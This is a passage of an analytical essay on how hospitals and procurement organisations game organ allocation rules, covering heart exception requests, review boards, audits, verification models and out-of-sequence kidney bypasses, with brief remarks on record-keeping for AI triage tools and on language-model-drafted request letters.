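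If a device seldom helps a certain kind of patient but always raises their priority, doctors probably use it partly for that reason. But some of these patients may have benefited from a pump. Others may have been as ill as ordinary status 2 patients without meeting the criteria. For them, the pump would have corrected a fault in the score, but an exception request would have done so without an invasive procedure. Anyone who finds this pattern should therefore check the criteria as well as the doctors' decisions.

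### When results are reported

The timing of reports can also reveal gaming, even when every reported result is true. The main example is liver centres' habit of reporting rises in a patient's priority promptly and falls only near the deadline. According to Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, the evidence comes from national records that Gordon, Katariya and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2021) analysed in a chapter of Muñoz-Rodríguez's doctoral dissertation.

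Auditors can look for inflated inputs by comparing when good and bad news is reported about the same kind of patient. An auditor who checked only whether the numbers were correct would find nothing wrong.

But the same pattern can appear at a hospital that reports every result on the day it arrives. Suppose a patient has a routine blood test at the end of each month, plus an extra test whenever he feels worse. The extra tests mostly find that his liver is failing faster, and those higher scores reach the registry in the middle of the month. If he improves, nobody tests him until the routine appointment, and the lower score arrives at the deadline.

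The hospital's laboratory records could separate the two explanations. If the laboratory found an improvement on day 10 and the registry received it on day 30, someone held it back, which wouldn't be the case if nobody took blood until day 30. Tests that the hospital ran but never reported would be the strongest sign of gaming, but the national registry doesn't contain them.

The harm from the delays depends on the patient. For the sickest patients, a centre can hold back a result for only a few days. It can wait much longer for patients with low scores, but an outdated score probably matters less when the patient is unlikely to be offered a liver.

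### Readings just past a threshold

Where a rule has a cliff edge, inflated readings should collect on the side that brings priority. One of the tests for status 1 through ECMO, for example, is a systolic blood pressure below 90. Suppose that researchers collected one reading from each of 420 patients and found the following:

| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Patients |
|---|---|
| 86–87 | 100 |
| 88–89 | 170 |
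| 90–91 | 40 |
| 92–93 | 110 |

Blood pressure varies smoothly across a large group, so each of the two middle bands should contain about 105 patients. The band just below the line has 65 too many and the band just above it has 65 too few, which suggests that some patients' readings were above the line but were recorded as below it. The shortage is as important as the excess, but researchers who had only the forms that hospitals submit would miss it, since a hospital has no reason to submit a form for a patient who doesn't qualify.

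Rounding can produce bumps like these, although it would usually favour 90 itself. Repeated measurement is harder to rule out. If a patient's pressure averages 93 with a standard deviation of 5, a single reading has a 27% chance of being below 90. With five independent readings in a day, the chance that at least one is below 90 rises to 80%. Intensive care staff measure unstable patients constantly for good medical reasons, so many of these patients will have a genuine qualifying reading even though their pressure is usually higher. The bedside monitor's full record would show whether the reported value was typical.

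A sudden jump in a score can look suspicious, especially if it carries the patient past a threshold. Since 2013, US liver patients with a MELD score of 35 or more have had access to organs from a wider area. Brock, Washburn and Marvin (2019), in *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases*, analysed 70,500 patients who joined the list in the ten years before that policy. At scores of 35 and above, at least 30% of the records followed a rise of ten points or more within 30 days. A program that flagged every such jump as possible gaming would therefore have flagged a large share of the sickest liver patients on the list, even though a score of 35 did not yet give them access to organs from a wider area.

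### Outcomes milder than the claimed urgency

One way to check a suspicious jump in a score is to see what happened to the patient next. If hospitals often inflated scores, patients with sudden jumps should do better than others with the same score, because some of them would be healthier than their scores indicate.

Brock and colleagues' results bear on gaming, although they were not looking for it. They counted patients who died or became too ill for a transplant. Among patients with the same current score, the rate of these outcomes was about 47% higher for those whose scores had jumped by ten points or more than for the rest. At scores from 16 to 20, the rate was 3.8 times as high. Most of the jumps were evidently real, and if anything the score understated these patients' risk. A small number of inflated scores could still go unnoticed in such an average.

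Lower mortality among patients with a given status would not prove gaming. Heart transplant candidates who hold the top two statuses by exception die less often than those who meet the criteria, and the reasons are not yet known. Mortality is even harder to interpret when patients qualify through a device such as a balloon pump, because the device also lowers their risk if it works. A patient who was in as much danger as the status implied may do well because of the pump.

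Emergency departments have the same problem when a nurse raises a patient's triage level and early treatment prevents the harm. A better check would use something that treatment couldn't have changed, such as a blood sample taken on arrival, which can be tested for existing heart muscle damage. Even then, a normal result doesn't make the nurse's decision wrong, because most patients who should be examined urgently for chest pain are not having a heart attack.

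Snyder describes research on hospital billing by Dafny (2005), which found that when insurers paid more for some diagnoses, hospitals recorded those diagnoses more often. There was little sign that patients stayed longer, had more procedures or survived more often. When recorded illness gets worse and nothing else changes, the difference is probably only in the records. This test works less well for balloon pumps, because a doctor who uses a pump to raise a patient's priority for a transplant also changes the treatment.

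### What an AI triage tool would have to record

All of this evidence comes from organ allocation and hospital billing, where the rules are fixed and public. None of it measures clinicians gaming a deployed AI triage tool. The same comparisons could be made for such a tool only if it kept the right records.

A hospital would need the first pain rating and the first recommendation, as well as the final ones, to detect a nurse who inflates a pain rating to get the recommendation she wants. Nurses in the departments that Taylor and colleagues studied recorded whether they agreed with the software, but that record would show such a nurse as having agreed.

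| Comparison | What the log needs | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a software update | The version in use, with the inputs for each patient | Nurses may record an input less carefully once it stops counting |
| First and final entries | Every entry with its time, including those that staff later changed | Staff correct typing errors, and patients get worse while they wait |
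| Between nurses or departments | Who entered each input, and how crowded the department was | Some shifts and places get sicker patients |
| Readings near a threshold | Values sent directly by monitors, next to those typed by hand | Rounding and repeated measurement |
| Claimed urgency and outcome | The original recommendation, the override, its stated reason and later test results | Early treatment may have prevented the harm |

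The stated reason for an override is less trustworthy than the other evidence, because someone gaming the system will give an acceptable reason. Reviewers can still check it against the record. If a nurse writes that a patient looked grey and breathless, the oxygen reading taken a minute later should usually be low.

Software updates could expose inflated inputs as the 2002 liver reform did. Suppose a new version stops using the pain rating. If the share of patients with severe recorded pain then falls from 30% to 20% within a month, some earlier ratings were probably inflated. The evidence would be stronger if the fall were largest in the most crowded departments, where a higher triage level shortens a patient's wait the most. A hospital group could also update its departments at different times, so that those still on the old version served as a comparison, much as the Canadian units did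 for heart devices.

Thresholds would be less useful for detecting inflated inputs than they are in organ allocation. A liver doctor can work out exactly how a higher creatinine would change a patient's score, but a nurse using a machine-learned tool usually can't tell which change in which input would move a patient to the next level. Inflated entries would then be spread across many values instead of clustering just past a threshold, so a smooth distribution would be poor evidence that nobody was gaming the tool.

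### The rise in pump use, read two ways

The figures on balloon pumps are good enough to support two quite different accounts of what US heart doctors did after 2018.

The first explanation is that doctors put heart pumps in patients who could have managed without them, because a pump qualified a patient for status 2 on the heart transplant waiting list. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* found that pump use rose only where it could help doctors obtain transplants. Patients with diseases that pumps seldom help also received them, and urgent listings increased although candidates overall were no sicker. Huckaby and colleagues reported that the share of candidates on pumps who survived to receive a heart rose from 76.4% to 89.8%, as would be expected if some of them had never been in much danger.

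On the second account, the old rules left pump patients waiting too long, and the new ones let doctors give the pump to people who needed it. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of how the rules changed treatment, notes that doctors can insert the pump through an artery near the shoulder, so patients can walk and exercise while they wait. It also discusses the suggestion that the rise in pump use reflects bias among doctors. If so, the characteristics of pump patients should have shifted after 2018, but Huckaby and colleagues found them similar before and after. They regard the pump as an effective way to keep patients alive until a transplant.

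The better survival fits both accounts, and a rough calculation suggests why. The recipients in the Huckaby data waited 35 days before the change and 15 days after it. If 76.4% of patients survive a 35-day wait and their daily risk stays the same, the share who survive a 15-day wait is

0.764^(15/35) ≈ 0.89.

That is almost exactly the 89.8% they observed. The calculation is crude, because the waiting times come only from recipients, while the survival figures include people who died. But shorter waits could account for nearly all the improvement, even if the patients were no healthier and the pumps worked no better.

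The fall in deaths among all high-urgency candidates is just as ambiguous. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports a death rate of 19% before the change and 7% after, with waits falling from 71 days to 19. Some of these patients were surely saved by getting a heart sooner. But if 100 candidates with a 20% risk of death are joined by 100 with a 6% risk, the death rate of the combined group is 13% even though nobody has been saved. The hearts that reached pump patients sooner were also no longer available to other candidates, and Quader and colleagues raise concerns about long waits for stable patients with durable implanted pumps, who have lower priority under the new rules.

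The evidence that priority influenced doctors' choice of device is much stronger than the evidence that their patients were less ill than status 2 implies. The extra devices at transplant centres went to people who had been admitted in shock, which is serious under any rule. "Similar characteristics" in a registry can mean similar ages and rates of diabetes, which are poor measures of how badly a heart is failing on a given day. The most useful evidence would be the blood pressure and heart output that doctors measured just before they inserted each pump. If those readings were clearly better after 2018 than before, doctors probably inserted many of the new pumps to get their patients status 2.

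## Reviewing and auditing requests for exceptions

A hospital that requests an exception must send its reasons to a review board, which can catch weak claims that registry data would not show. In the US, though, about a quarter of heart candidates with exception requests receive a heart before the board receives the form.

### The path of a heart request

Suppose a man with a failing heart meets the criteria for status 4, but his doctor believes he belongs at status 2. The doctor writes an explanation and submits the form, and the man moves to status 2 at once.

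The man stays at status 2 throughout the process that Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) describe in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*. The form takes a median of three days to reach the review board. One board member then has up to three days to vote, and if that member can't, an alternate has another four. The other members then vote, the majority decides, and the chair breaks any tie.

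If the board approves the request, the patient keeps status 2 until it expires, and the hospital can then apply for an extension, which starts the process again. If the board refuses, the hospital can accept the decision, in which case he drops back to status 4, or appeal to the board and then to OPTN's heart committee. He keeps status 2 during the appeals.

A status 1 exception lasts only seven days. If the form takes three days to arrive and the vote passes to the alternate, the other members might not vote until day ten, after the exception has expired.

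Reviewers from another region judge a hospital's requests. Under the pairings for October 2025 to September 2026 in OPTN's *Review boards*, for example, region 1's requests go to region 6, and region 6's go to region 9. No two regions review each other's requests, which makes it harder to trade favours. But the reviewers come from transplant programmes that also file requests, so as a group they have some reason to be lenient.

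### How often boards say yes

Ahn and colleagues studied the 30,369 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and May 2025. Hospitals requested exceptions for 11,508 of them, or 38%. Counting extensions, the boards reviewed 32,714 requests and approved 96.9%. Approval rates ranged only from 94.5% to 97.9% between regions, but hospitals differed widely in how often they asked. The median hospital requested exceptions for 25.9% of its candidates, while some made no requests and others made one for every candidate.

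More than half of the requests were for status 2, and 7.9% were for status 1. OPTN (2025) reports that exceptions accounted for more than 60% of adult status 1 assignments and more than 50% of adult status 2 assignments in data the heart committee saw in July 2025. This makes the standard harder to apply, because a reviewer who compares a new patient with the status 2 patients they usually see is now mostly comparing that patient with other exceptions.

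A 96.9% approval rate would be reasonable if doctors requested exceptions only for patients who deserved them. The boards do seem to take severity into account, because the patients they turned down were less ill on average. Only 1.6% of patients with a denial were on ECMO when they joined the list, compared with 12.1% of those whose requests were all approved, and more of the patients with a denial had a durable implanted pump. But the boards deny few requests, and Ahn and colleagues cite research showing that most denials are reversed on appeal. The lower death rates among patients with exceptions at statuses 1 and 2, described earlier, also make it hard to believe that nearly all of these requests met the standard.

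The number of requests may have risen further since the study ended. In September 2025, OPTN tightened the rules for balloon pumps, and hospitals must now show that drugs failed to stabilise the patient before the pump went in. The heart committee expected more exception requests at first, as programmes adapted (OPTN, 2025). Some patients with a temporary device who no longer qualify for status 2 have no direct route to status 3 either, so their doctors may need an exception to list them at status 3.

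The committee also heard that the boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, far more than the average of about 410 requests a month that Ahn and colleagues counted. The higher figures include some forms for ordinary listings, and the use of exceptions has grown, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

### Hearts transplanted before review

Of the 11,508 patients, 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart while their forms were still on the way to the board. That number rose significantly over the study period. It understates how many patients received a heart before a decision, because the registry records when a board received a form but not when it decided. Assuming that boards decided three days after receiving a form, Ahn and colleagues estimated the number at 4,995, or 43%.

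The boards later approved most of these requests, but 174 patients had already received a heart through a request that the board then refused. At transplant, 74 of these patients held status 1 and 86 held status 2. Without the exception, 48 of the 74 would have been at status 2, only one step lower. The status 2 group is more troubling because half of its patients would have been at status 4 and another 24 at status 6.

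Patients with a denied request were somewhat less likely to get a heart before the form arrived than those whose requests succeeded (19.1% against 27.2% within two weeks). Ahn and colleagues attribute this mainly to the groups' different sizes, but being smaller doesn't by itself lower a group's rate. Blood type may be a better explanation. Patients with type O blood can accept hearts only from type O donors, and 56.1% of the patients with a denial had type O, compared with 46.6% of the others.

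The researchers could trace the donor heart's ranked list for 163 of the 174 transplants. If the recipients had held their proper status, those hearts could have gone first to 11,374 other candidates, about 70 per heart. This count is cautious because it assumes each recipient would have ranked first among candidates with that status.

The 163 hearts could have gone to only 163 of the 11,374 people who were skipped. Over the next six weeks, 34.2% of the skipped candidates received another heart, and 1.4% died or became too ill for a transplant. If the patients who should have received the 163 hearts faced the same risk, two or three of them died or became too ill in that time. They were probably sicker than the average skipped candidate, so the number could be higher. The people who did get the hearts would also have run some risk by waiting.

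Some of the 174 may also have deserved their place. Repeated dangerous heart rhythms can qualify a patient for status 2, but the registry records them only if the hospital applies on that ground. A hospital that learned of a refusal promptly might have taken new measurements and met the criteria. It might also have won an appeal, which it had much less reason to file once the patient had received a heart. On a new risk score based mainly on blood tests, the 86 patients at status 2 had a median of 40 when they joined the list, compared with 39 for patients whose requests all succeeded. The second group includes people who asked for lower statuses, so the comparison is rough, but the 174 weren't obviously healthy.

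Ahn and colleagues want boards to review exception requests before a patient's status changes. They say they are not calling for exceptions to be abolished, and they consider them necessary for patients whom the six statuses represent poorly. One example is a patient who has few chances of a match because their immune system would attack most donor hearts.

### Would earlier review endanger urgent patients?

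Under prospective review, a patient in shock could die while the board deliberates. Ahn and colleagues found that 124 of the 11,508 patients, or 1.1%, died or became too ill for a transplant before the form arrived. Three days after it arrived, the total was 196, or 1.7%. They take these low rates as a sign that prospective review would be reasonably safe.

The rates somewhat understate the risk of prospective review, because these patients already held the higher status and thousands of them avoided the danger by getting a heart. Under prospective review, most of the 4,995 patients who had a transplant by the assumed decision date would have waited longer. If the extra wait had carried the same 1.1% risk as the time in transit, about 54 more of them would have died or become too ill for a transplant, which is roughly eight a year. This could easily be an underestimate, because patients who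 get a heart within days tend to hold the highest statuses.

Prospective review would probably save lives overall, even though some patients with sound requests would die because of the delay. The hearts they would have received would go to other candidates. Those who meet the standard criteria for statuses 1 and 2 are at greater risk, so giving them some of these hearts could well prevent more deaths than the delay would cause.

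Faster reviews would reduce that drawback. The boards received 2,583 requests for status 1 over the study period, or about one a day nationwide. A doctor on call could plausibly rule on each within hours. Doing the same for status 2 would be harder because there are about seven requests a day, and many of those patients are seriously ill too.

### National boards for livers and for children

Supporters of prospective review often cite liver allocation. Since May 2019, a National Liver Review Board has judged requests for extra MELD points that don't fall under a standard rule, and it decides before the patient gets the points. Ahn and colleagues, citing a two-year monitoring report, say that decisions became faster and approval rates fell significantly, with no effect on waiting-list deaths.

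This is good evidence that a board can be stricter without more patients dying, but it doesn't show what happens when late review becomes early review, because the national board centralised a process that was already prospective. The change also brought detailed written guidance, which the board has kept updating, so the improvement could be due to the guidance, having one board instead of several, or both. Livers also tend to fail more slowly than hearts in shock, and a patient with a small liver tumour can usually wait a few days for an answer.

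A national board also reviews exception requests for children's heart transplants. OPTN's *National Heart Review Board for Pediatrics* explains that doctors were listing more children at high urgency by exception after changes to the allocation rules, while few regional board members came from children's programmes. The new board gave each active paediatric programme a place, and OPTN (2020) describes it as largely a copy of the liver board. Research cited by Ahn and colleagues found that exceptions for the most urgent children varied less between hospitals after the board began work. The board's reviewers can also see the full history of a case, while reviewers of adult cases can see only part of it, if any.

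The children's programme also had an exception for a whole group. In June 2025, when heart pumps for children were in short supply, OPTN issued emergency guidance for urgent candidates who couldn't get one, and set a date to reconsider it. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports in *OPTN Board approves removal of OPTN guidance on shortages* that supply recovered and the Board withdrew the guidance in December. But doctors request most exceptions for adults one patient at a time, and nobody has to decide whether the underlying problem has gone away.

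### Plans to change adult review

In August 2025, members of OPTN's heart committee discussed a rising number of exception requests for adults, perceived misuse, inconsistent review boards and a lack of consequences (OPTN, 2025). They also noted that long waits push doctors to request exceptions for patients who may not meet the criteria. The following month, they chose exception reform as one of their next two projects. Ideas included a national board for adults and either prospective review or a hybrid of early and late review. Some members wanted clear-cut requests to skip the boards.

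HRSA reports that OPTN's Board approved new policy projects on 12 December 2025 but does not name them. Four days later, the agenda for OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) set aside 65 of 90 minutes for planning changes to heart exceptions and review boards, so these changes were probably one of the projects. Progress in 2026 looks slow. OPTN (2026) reports that the Board was temporarily unable to conduct official business in March, and Ahn and colleagues still described OPTN as deliberating in June. In September, a review announced in the Journal of Cardiac Failure's *DCD Heart Transplant Outcomes Remain Stable During Rapid U.S. Expansion* (2026) was still recommending standardised criteria for exceptions.

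Even a firm decision might take a long time to affect patients. The Board approved the stricter balloon pump rules in December 2023, and they took effect 21 months later.

### Sanctions on paper and in practice

If a hospital transplants a patient under an exception request that the board later denies, the case goes to the heart committee under OPTN policy. The heart committee may refer it to the Membership and Professional Standards Committee, which investigates breaches of policy and can put a transplant programme on probation. Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether anyone investigated the 174 cases or whether any hospital faced consequences.

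OPTN treats the boards' work as confidential medical peer review. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be candid about colleagues, but it also prevents other doctors from learning what happens to people who abuse exceptions, so any sanction deters only the person who receives it.

Another obstacle is that OPTN's written guidance for reviewers isn't policy, and OPTN doesn't enforce it as such. The guidance covers topics such as congenital heart disease and shock at status 2, but a hospital that files a request well outside it breaks no rule. The heart committee wants to move the most important parts into policy, partly so that reviewers can refuse requests with more confidence.

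OPTN can act severely, as it did in the Houston case, but that case involved allegations of false records. An exaggerated request is far harder to punish, because the doctor can nearly always call it an honest opinion.

### Random checks and penalties

A regulator that can't investigate every request can investigate a random sample and punish the worst cases. Suppose that a weak request brings a doctor a net gain *G*, that auditors examine a share *p* of requests in depth, that they recognise a weak request with probability *d*, and that the sanction costs the doctor *S*. The audit deters weak requests if

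*p* × *d* × *S* > *G*.

Auditors also condemn some sound requests. If they do so with probability *w*, an honest doctor faces an expected penalty of *p* × *w* × *S*. The table uses invented values, with *G* = 4, *d* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1.

| Share of requests audited | Smallest sanction that removes the gain | Expected penalty for a sound request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 20 | 0.5 |
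| 100% | 5 | 0.5 |

Auditing fewer requests and imposing heavier sanctions saves a great deal of work and deters weak requests just as well. It doesn't lower the expected penalty for honest doctors, which is always *G* × *w*/*d*. Only more accurate auditors can reduce it. If auditors wrongly condemn a doctor, the penalty is twenty times as large under the first scheme as under the last.

The size of a sanction is also limited. Closing a transplant programme hurts the patients on its list, so a regulator will hesitate to do it over one doubtful request, and doctors know that. If the largest credible sanction is 20, auditing 5% of requests leaves most of the gain in place.

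Random checks can also show how many requests are unjustified, which the approval rate can't. This may be more useful than the deterrence. At the average rate in the study, hospitals file about 4,900 heart requests a year, so a 5% audit would cover about 250. If 25 of those were unjustified, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%, assuming that the auditors judged correctly.

Retrospective checks are also the natural choice for AI triage in an emergency department, where a patient with chest pain cannot wait for a board to vote. A hospital could draw a random sample of overrides and ask experienced nurses to rate the same patients, using what was known on arrival and without seeing the outcomes. No published study of a deployed AI triage tool appears to have done this, and the evidence from organ boards applies only by analogy.

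### Checking before the organ is gone

Penalties matter less if the allocator can check a claim before handing over the organ, because it can then reject a false claim. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best way to do this when an allocator has one item and several people want it. Each person knows how much good the item would do them, but the allocator can find out only by paying for a check. Nobody pays for the item, and the only penalty for lying is not getting it.

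The best rule has a default recipient, who gets the item without a check unless someone else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a set threshold. In that case, the allocator checks the person whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost, who may still be the default recipient, and gives them the item if the claim is true.

Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, are candidates for one heart, and each has a need that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Ana is the default recipient, and a check is worthwhile only if it raises the recipient's expected need by more than 8 points. If Ben claims a need of 40 or less, Ana gets the heart without a check, and her expected need is 50. If he claims exactly 40, choosing the sicker patient would raise the expected need to 58, so a check would just break even. If he claims more than 40, a check is worthwhile, and the sicker patient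 gets the heart.

Neither patient gains by lying. Ben can exaggerate his claim to get above 40, but then he gets the heart only if a check confirms it. Ana's claim makes no difference when Ben's is low, and when his is high, she faces a check too.

US heart allocation resembles this model in having a default, the ranking by standard criteria, which an exception request seeks to override. The crucial difference is that the board checks the request only after the patient has moved up.

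The model assumes that checks are always accurate and that need is a single number, but neither is true of a dying patient. It also implies that, if the patients are otherwise alike, the best default is the one whose claim is most expensive to check, because that saves the most money. It would be hard to defend giving someone a heart for that reason.

### Asking for more after good news

Ana and Ben's needs don't change while the allocator decides, but real patients get better and worse. The model by Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, described earlier, allows for this by covering two periods. The allocator wants the final decision to match the patient's condition in the second period. The centre wants priority for its patient whatever that condition is, and it can hide a result but not fake one.

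The allocator's requests for tests depend on the last result when centres are self-interested, but wouldn't if centres were perfectly candid. A simple example shows why. Suppose that a patient's condition has an 80% chance of staying the same from one month to the next, and that the centre learns the current condition half the time without a special test. A correct decision is worth 1 to the allocator, and priority is worth 1 to the centre. Each test subtracts 0.15 from the allocator's payoff and 0.12 from the centre's.

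| Last report | Value to allocator without asking for a test | Value if it asks for one |
|---|---|---|
| Patient not urgent | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Patient urgent | 0.80 | 0.85 |

After reporting that a patient isn't urgent, the centre will tell the allocator if it learns that the patient has got worse. The patient has become urgent in 20% of cases and the centre learns of half of them, so the allocator is wrong only 10% of the time and doesn't need to ask for a test. After reporting that the patient is urgent, the centre won't disclose any improvement, and the allocator is wrong 20% of the time. Asking for a test is then worthwhile, because the allocator can withdraw priority if the centre doesn't respond.

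The result depends on what tests cost. If a test cost the centre in this example less than 0.10, it would test its non-urgent patients anyway and report only the results that helped its case, leaving the allocator worse off. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that when testing is free for the centre, an allocator who doesn't want a test must ignore any result that arrives anyway. When tests are cheap for both sides, the allocator can go back to treating all patients alike.

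A hospital that wants to extend a high status is in the same position as the centre whose last report was favourable. OPTN now extends status 2 for a patient on a balloon pump only if the hospital shows that it tried to take the patient off the pump, with drugs to support the heart, and failed. This attempt is far harder on the patient than a blood test. The heart committee has also discussed term limits for exceptions, and time limits for patients at statuses 1 and 2 who turn out to be in less danger than expected. Both would require proof from people who already have priority.

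### Written justifications and language models

Much of an exception request is a free-text narrative in which the hospital explains why the patient is as urgent as others at the requested status. The narrative has no set categories, which Ahn and colleagues say makes the reasons difficult to study. OPTN has offered a template for status 2 requests in its *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation*, and the heart committee has proposed making structured data compulsory.

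Request forms include free text because a patient who fitted the boxes would seldom need an exception. But free text favours well-written requests. A language model can now turn a few notes into a fluent, well-organised letter in seconds, which makes requests easier to make and so adds to the gaming pressure described earlier. It could also help an overworked doctor at a small hospital who has a deserving patient but struggles with paperwork.

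If language models wrote the letters, reviewers could no longer treat a careful letter as a sign of a strong request. Suppose that 70 of 100 requests are strong, and that doctors write careful letters for 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. Of the 65 careful letters, only nine, or 14%, are for weak requests. If a language model writes all 100 letters equally well, that share rises to 30%, the same as among all requests. A model can also add plausible clinical detail that nobody measured, and a busy doctor may sign the letter without noticing. The patient would then move up because of an error rather than gaming.

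US health insurance offers a preview of how software could affect exception requests. Under prior authorisation, a doctor has to justify a treatment before the insurer agrees to pay. Doctors now use software to draft these requests, and insurers use it to process them. The insurer at least has a financial reason to be sceptical. A board reviewing heart transplant exceptions gains nothing by refusing, and the patients who would lose their place never see the request.

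Software could also help reviewers, probably most safely with clerical work such as extracting blood pressure and drug doses from a narrative, comparing them with the hospital's records and flagging what is missing. Letting a model recommend decisions is riskier, because doctors would soon learn which phrases make it recommend approval. Training it on past decisions would also be a mistake. The boards have approved 96.9% of requests, so a program could match nearly all their decisions by approving every request, without being able to recognise a weak one.

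## When the allocator skips its own ranking

A US organ procurement organisation can bypass patients on the list without asking anyone, whereas a hospital that wants an exception has to persuade a review board, if only after the fact. The organisation does this by offering the organ directly to a hospital it expects to accept. In kidney allocation, that hospital can then choose any of its patients, whatever their rank (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). Hospitals with higher-ranked patients may never learn that the kidney was available.

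The stated reason for skipping the ranking is to save organs that might otherwise go to waste. About one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time, according to KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026). A bypass doesn't make any patient look sicker, so it is gaming only if the organisation exaggerates the risk that an organ will be wasted.

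It is disputed whether the rules allow procurement organisations to skip the list at all. Anagnostides and colleagues think the policy permits it but call the threshold for doing so opaque and subjective. In a June 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) repeats the government's lawyers' view that the federal provision on wastage covers only transplant hospitals. On their reading, a hospital that has received an organ its intended patient can't use may give it to another suitable patient, but a procurement organisation may not use the provision to skip the list. OPTN maintained that some bypasses comply with policy.

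### Why speed pays

Mondaq's *OPO Hospital Waiver Litigation* explains that Medicare grades organ procurement organisations in tiers under a 2020 rule, and that the current certification period ends in late 2026. The grades depend on how many organs an organisation recovers and how many of those are transplanted. KSAT reports that a pending decision could close some of the 55 organisations. The organisations object that surgeons decide whether to accept an organ, and some have sued.

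The hospitals have the opposite incentive. ASN, the professional society of US kidney specialists, notes that performance ratings make some transplant programmes cautious about imperfect kidneys. An organisation with such a kidney can offer it to each cautious hospital on the list in turn, or skip to one more willing to accept it.

Until recently, the allocator risked little by skipping its own ranking. The committee that reviews bypasses closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. In the earlier model of gaming pressure, skipping the ranking offered a large gain with a penalty close to zero.

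### How a bypass enters the records

The organisation enters a code for each patient it skips. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that can indicate a bypass:

- 861, an operational reason at the procurement organisation;
- 862, donor medical urgency;
- 863, no offer because of an attempt at expedited placement;
- 887, not offered, expedited placement;
- 799, "other", with a written explanation.

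Yu and colleagues found about 15 million such entries on the lists for kidneys transplanted between 2020 and 2024 (they did not search for code 887). One patient can account for many entries because each donor produces a new list. About 91% of the entries used code 863, which indicates that the organisation was trying to place the kidney quickly but does not give the reason for the urgency.

Code 799 is harder to interpret. In its March 2025 plan for dealing with bypasses, OPTN points out that organisations also use it innocently, for instance when they rerun a list and mark the patients whose hospitals have already refused. Someone therefore has to read the explanations. The codes can also miss bypasses. Yu and colleagues describe open offers in which the hospitals themselves enter refusals for everyone above the eventual recipient, so that the list appears to have been followed in order.

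The organisations under scrutiny write most of the evidence about themselves. HRSA accepted a definition based on the codes, but it expected practice to shift and asked OPTN to watch for violations the codes would not capture.

### The rise and the partial fall

About 1 in 45 transplanted organs went to recipients out of sequence in 2018, rising to nearly 1 in 5 by 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, so about 8,000 organs went out of sequence that year.

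Kidneys made up more than half of these. The table adds up the yearly counts from Yu and colleagues. Its last two columns show the median list position at which the bypass began and the median number of hospitals that had received an offer by then. These two columns cover only donors with one kidney placed in order and the other by bypass.

| Year | Kidneys placed by bypass | Position where bypass began | Hospitals offered the kidney first |
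|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 10 |

In 2024, 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors were allocated out of sequence. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for livers, from 5% to 18%, with bypasses again starting earlier and earlier.

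In February 2025, days before the *New York Times* published its findings, HRSA ordered OPTN to produce a remediation plan. In June 2025, 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. That is about a quarter below the 2024 level, if the two figures count the same thing. The order and the publicity may have caused the fall, but the public dashboard that supplied the June figure can't have, because the government launched it only in late August. A month is also a short period, and organisations that knew regulators were counting codes had a reason to use fewer of them, whether or not they skipped fewer patients.

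### What an early start says about rescue

An organisation that leaves the list at position 393 has good evidence that the kidney is hard to place, but one that leaves at position 28 has much less. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) analyses kidneys that followed the ordinary list. At the start of the list, a kidney had a 20% chance of eventually being discarded. Among those still unplaced after position 100, 58% were discarded. About 90% of the kidneys that were eventually accepted had been accepted by position 100. Half of the bypasses in 2024 began before position 30, when many of the kidneys might still have been placed in the usual way.

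The fall from 393 to 28 exaggerates the change in behaviour, though. Most of it happened between 2020 and 2021, while the number of hospitals with an offer barely moved, from 14 to 13. In 2021 a new rule ended the priority for the procurement organisation's own area and ranked patients within circles around the donor hospital. The top of the list probably now mixes patients from many hospitals, where it once held hundreds from a few. If ten hospitals have turned a kidney down, the organisation has some evidence that it is hard to place, even if only 28 of their patients were ranked ahead of the bypass.

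According to *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), Eurotransplant, the organ-matching body in the Göttingen case, can leave its standard procedure after only five hospitals refuse a kidney because of the donor or the organ's quality. In the American bypasses that began before position 100, hospitals had more often cited something about the patient, such as antibodies against that donor. Such a refusal is weak evidence of whether the next patient could use the kidney.

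A defender could also say that experienced staff recognise a hard-to-place kidney before anyone has refused it, and that waiting for a hundred refusals would waste the hours in which it could be saved. Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patients' group, opposes such "anticipatory" departures from the ranking because they leave too much room for favouritism. Whether they are justified depends on how well anyone can predict which kidneys will be hard to place.

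Pollack and colleagues tested this with machine learning on past data. Their models estimate the probability *p* that a kidney will find a taker within 100 offers. Leaving a difficult kidney on the list has a cost of 1, and skipping the list needlessly has a cost of β. A bypass is then the better choice when

*p* < 1 / (1 + β).

If β is 0.5, so that a needless bypass counts as half as bad as leaving a difficult kidney on the list, the organisation should skip the list whenever *p* is below two-thirds. If β is 2, the threshold drops to one-third. Much of the public argument about bypassing is about what β should be.

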